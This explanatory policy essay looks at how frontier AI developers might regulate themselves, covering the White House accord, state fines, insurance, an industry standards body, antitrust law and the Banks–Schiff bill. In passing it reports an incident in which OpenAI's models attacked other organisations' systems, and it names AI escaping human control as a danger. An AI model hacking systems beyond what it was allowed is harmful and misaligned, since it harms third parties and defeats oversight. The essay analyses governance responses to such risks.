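Amodei wrote in September that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He said every frontier developer should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them". Nuclear utilities reasoned similarly after Three Mile Island. Amodei could have used the attack to win customers from OpenAI, but he called on developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards. Within days, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and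 Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

The incident may have hastened this cooperation rather than caused it. Hassabis had publicly proposed a standards body by 14 July, and The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were in talks before Amodei's essay appeared.

The incident also failed to unite the industry. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Donald Trump against a standards body (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Some of the blame also fell on OpenAI alone. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models first attacked other organisations' systems (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Readers of that report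 might conclude that OpenAI was careless, and its rivals would then have less to fear than if the public blamed AI companies in general.

AI developers also have less reason than the utilities did to fear that another accident could shut them all down, because the White House responded to AI accidents by asking developers to police themselves. The incident gave some leading developers a reason to cooperate, but it was a much weaker shared threat than Three Mile Island was for the utilities.

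### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of controls and audits. Each company should have:

1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the models from hacking other systems
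2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether they work
4. a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that never hired an auditor would owe no fine under the accord.

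The accord also gives rivals no part in enforcement. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", whereas the nuclear utilities came to treat each other's safety as their own concern. The directors' committee has the most power to act on a bad audit, since a board can dismiss a chief executive. But those directors answer to shareholders, who may lose money if the company delays a release.

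Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. But someone would first have to discover the breach, and under the accord the auditor reports to the board and has no stated duty to tell the public.

The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

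### What the states can do

State law provides the clearest penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework. New York's law sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

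These sums are tiny for the largest developers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million every 11 minutes. If skipping a test let a company of that size release a model one day sooner, the extra sales could easily exceed the fine.

A lawsuit could hurt a developer more than the fine. The state could demand internal emails and test results, and people harmed by the model could use any that became public as evidence in their own cases. A bank or hospital might also hesitate to buy from a developer that a court had found in breach of its safety promises.

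The laws mostly enforce what each developer has promised, so they are of limited use against a company that breaks a standard its rivals share. Suppose four developers promise to test whether each of their models could help someone develop biological weapons, and a fifth leaves that test out of its framework. California could punish any of the four for skipping the test but would struggle to punish the fifth.

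The Illinois audits will begin in 2028. They could give the state evidence that a company has broken its framework, which an outsider would rarely have. New York's law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises banks and insurers, to assess large developers and publish an annual report.

Congress could remove some of these penalties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Unless federal law replaced the fines and audits, developers would have less to lose by breaking their promises.

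The federal government can impose a harsher penalty. In June, it used an export-control directive to stop foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and an order like that could cost a company far more than a state fine. But developers have no agreed standard for when to expect one, so the threat gives them little guidance about which precautions to take.

### Inspections and threats

Penalties matter less if nobody looks for violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had formally committed to policing their own compliance, and Short and Toffel examined which of them did so.

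Plants were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel argue that a threat can undermine managers' own motivation to comply, so they do just enough to make the threat go away. Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, which suggests that self-regulation works worst for the firms that most need to improve.

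Short and Toffel's result complicates Dawson and Segerson's model, in which the threat of a tax sustains a voluntary agreement. A threat may persuade firms to sign, but regular inspection seems to do more to make them comply. Short and Toffel observed plants rather than assigning them to different treatments, so other differences between the plants could explain part of the result.

AI developers face little of the surveillance that worked for those plants. No government inspector visits them regularly. Embedded evaluators come closest, but they work at the companies' invitation. A state inspector could also report a breach to a regulator without asking the company which parts of the report to remove. If the finding about poor records also applies to AI developers, the accord is least likely to change a developer such as xAI, whose practices fell furthest short of it at signing.

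### Insurance

An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, and a company that could not operate without cover would have to meet the insurer's conditions. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Which effect is stronger depends on how the insurance works.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the 2025 paper on insuring frontier AI, finds regulation by insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers. The market gives companies little reason to prevent such accidents, and managers tend to underestimate dangers they have never experienced. An insurer that might have to pay has a reason to correct both problems by inspecting the company and setting conditions for coverage.

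The paper concludes that governments would have to intervene to make this happen in AI. One option is to require developers to buy catastrophe insurance, ideally from a specialised insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. The paper proposes barring pure captives, which are insurers owned entirely by the company they insure. A developer that used one would meet the requirement without being subject to anyone else's judgement.

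Mutual insurance would also give rival developers a financial interest in each other's conduct. Suppose five developers agree to share all losses equally, up to $10 billion per accident. One of them removes a safeguard, which raises its yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 2%. The group's expected losses rise by $100 million a year, and the other four bear $80 million of that. They would want the right to inspect that developer and make it pay the full $100 million.

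American nuclear operators already share some losses like this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor.

Frontier developers have no comparable duty to insure, so the threat of losing cover has little force today. A large company can go without catastrophe insurance, and would have good reason to if the premium were high. Insurers would also struggle to set the premium. They can price car insurance from millions of past crashes, but no AI model has yet caused the kind of disaster that would matter most, so they would have to rely on evaluators' judgements, which can vary widely.

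Even mandatory insurance would leave the largest losses uncovered. If a law required $10 billion of insurance and a developer risked causing $1 trillion of damage, the premium would reflect only the first 1% of that damage. The developer would still pay for inspections and obey the insurer's conditions, which might also reduce the chance of the larger disaster.

### A regulator run by the industry

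In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned a body of their own, which as of late September they tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They now plan to go ahead without federal oversight.

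| | FINRA | The planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Firms that sell securities to the public, which generally must join by law | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it, and no law makes anyone join |
| What it sets rules for | How brokers treat their customers and run their firms | Testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors |
| Government's role | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | None planned |
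| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out as of September |

Expulsion from FINRA can end a brokerage firm's business, because the law generally requires membership. If the new authority expelled an AI developer, the developer could keep selling its models. It would lose any benefits of membership, but the authority would no longer have any influence over it. The Canadian chemical association faced the same dilemma.

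Federal agencies, hospitals or insurers could make membership more valuable, without a new law, by dealing only with developers that the authority has certified. An expelled developer would then lose sales. The authority would still have to be willing to expel one of its founders, which may also pay a large share of its budget.

Having the authority certify auditors could be the most useful part of the plan. An auditor that depends on one developer's fees might hesitate to fail that developer, as the New York garages hesitated to fail cars. If the authority could withdraw an auditor's certificate for leniency, an auditor that went easy on one developer would risk losing all its clients.

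The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would decide whether such a regulator worked. By September, the companies had given up government backing, the design choice that makes FINRA's penalties so effective. Stan reports that Bill Gates, among others, has said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

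Developers that want to punish a rival or slow down together also face a legal problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone whose business or property is injured by such an agreement can sue for three times the damage. The act does not stop a company from pausing alone, because that involves no agreement, but an agreement between two companies to pause could violate it by limiting what their customers can buy.

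A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. Companies can defend an agreement by arguing that it improves competition, for example by giving buyers better information, but not by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The usual argument for AI developers slowing down together comes close to the one the court rejected.

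Joint penalties carry a similar risk. In the late 1950s, the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas firms run by a broker named Harold Silver, and refused to explain why. Silver sued, and in 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the exchange had broken antitrust law, because its duty to regulate its members did not justify acting without notice or a hearing. An AI authority that told cloud companies to stop serving a careless developer could face the same claim. It would be more vulnerable than the exchange, since no securities law or federal agency would back it.

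Customers filed a suit in September claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI illegally coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming people who pay for subscriptions (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The suit may fail, but the cost of defending it could discourage others from discussing a pause.

The legal uncertainty also discourages cooperation that is probably legal. According to Just Security, an online publication on law and national security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Small companies may find it even harder to cooperate because they have fewer lawyers. AI companies also benefit from emphasising the uncertainty, since it gives them an explanation for not cooperating and an argument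 for special treatment.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a special exemption. Many would prefer government guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. A letter could come faster than a new law and cover a specific plan, but it would not stop customers from suing. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not claim to have surveyed a representative group, so the responses are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each view is.

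### What the Banks–Schiff bill would permit

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about certain dangers from AI, including theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that escape human control or improve themselves dangerously. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those dangers.

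Suppose two developers find that their next models could greatly help someone make a biological weapon. Under the bill, they could agree to withhold both models until they had better filters. They would not need the Justice Department's permission, but they would first have to send the head of its Antitrust Division a written notice describing the danger and the limits they planned to adopt.

If a subscriber then sued, the companies would have to show that they had probably acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the danger. The bill allows other motives only an "insubstantial part" in the decision, so the defence could fail if an executive had written in an email that the delay was welcome because it would let the company sell more of its old model. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop the agreement, but would have to show that it would probably increase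 the danger overall, as it might if the pause let a less careful developer take the lead.

| What developers might do together | Risk under present law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about an attack | Probably low, though lawyers hesitate | Exempt if they act in good faith and only for security |
| Share a method for testing dangerous models | Probably low if each remains free to decide what to release | Exempt on the same conditions |
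| Agree to delay a dangerous model | High | Exempt after written notice |
| Cut off supplies to a developer that breaks the agreement | High | Doubtful |

The last row matters most for enforcement. A summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. The bill itself is less clear, because its boycott clause refers only to the exemption for sharing information, not the one for joint delays. A chip company that refused to supply a reckless developer might argue that it was helping to limit dangerous training. A court could easily disagree, and few companies would want to be the first to test that argument.

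The bill would therefore help developers make an agreement more than it would help them punish anyone for breaking it. The bill exempts the written notices from freedom of information requests, so the public might not learn that an agreement existed. In that case, customers and journalists could not criticise a company for breaking it.

The sponsors have emphasised foreign threats more than joint slowdowns. Senator Jim Banks said in a statement from his office (2026) that American companies must be able to "collaboratively defend against our adversaries". Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

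### Who would write the rules

Critics of all these plans fear that the largest developers would write rules to suit themselves. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that leading firms would write rules that burden smaller rivals.

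Much of that burden comes from fixed costs. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, compliance takes 0.04% of revenue at a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 10% at one with $200 million. The smaller developer might otherwise have spent that money on dozens of researchers.

Large developers could also define safety as whatever they already do. For example, a company that sells access to a model over the internet can monitor how customers use it, but a company that lets people download its model cannot. A rule requiring monitoring would protect the public from some misuse, but it would also remove a cheap competitor. Honest experts from the leading companies might propose such a rule without noticing that it helped their employers, because it matched how they already worked.

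A slower pace may also benefit the leading developer. If every developer must wait three months before using a new model to build the next one, the leader stays ahead while its rivals wait to catch up. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao think the companies' request for an antitrust exemption is a ruse (Hanley and Rao 2026, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

American industry has misused safety standards before. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit had paid for about 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies in 1988, but by then the plastic makers had lost years of sales.

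Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. Amodei also pointed out that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would lose business by harming them.

Most of SB 53's duties do not apply to start-ups, which is a good answer to the claim that the law crushes them. It is a weaker answer for a company that is growing towards the $500 million revenue threshold and may soon compete with Anthropic directly. It also has little bearing on an authority that three of the largest developers would run, since they could choose its threshold.

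The threshold for computing power is also disputed. Sara Hooker, then at Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and danger is uncertain and changes quickly. Better methods let developers get more from each operation. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that took about 10²⁵. The newer model would be just as dangerous but well below California's threshold.

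Heim and Koessler defended a limited use of these thresholds the same year, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training it, and outsiders can check that figure more easily than they can measure danger. The paper recommended using the thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, rather than to decide which safeguards a model needs. A company just below the threshold can still escape that examination, but testing models' abilities instead would make every small developer pay to prove that its model was harmless.

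Government supervision can reduce the danger of capture. FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members, and the SEC can reject FINRA's rules. An AI authority could adopt similar arrangements, but if three founders chose the public members themselves, they would still have considerable influence.

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress write the main rules. The outline has five principles:

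- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors
- pacing of frontier development.

A law like this would apply to developers that refused to join a voluntary body. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal limit do not need to agree on one among themselves. A regulator could punish clear violations, such as denying an evaluator access. But Anthropic would still lobby over the details, and Amodei acknowledged in September that advocating regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. Whatever lawmakers think of Amodei's motives, they can test a proposed rule by asking whether it would cost Anthropic as much as it would cost a smaller rival.

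### Developers outside the agreement

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, while the four developers without a safety framework (Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) are foreign. An American authority could not expel them because they would never have joined, and a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no property or staff in the US.

Models that people can download are even harder to control. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model running on its own computers can switch the model off, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A fine might make the developer more careful next time but would not remove those copies. Online platforms could refuse to host the model and large companies could refuse to use it, but a criminal would still need only one copy.

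A single careless developer outside an agreement can also weaken it, because the competitor clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic cover rivals from any country. If a Chinese developer released a dangerous model without safeguards, an American developer could use that as an excuse to relax its own safeguards.

A joint slowdown would also use up American developers' lead. Suppose Chinese companies are 6 to 12 months behind, as Amodei estimates, and the agreement delays American progress by three months each year. If the Chinese companies kept up their present pace, they would catch up in two to four years. They would take longer if they depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy. The US could also slow them by restricting their supply of advanced chips, which is why Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China.

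Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time of the accord, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). But the White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other about accidents, but not to penalise the companies responsible.
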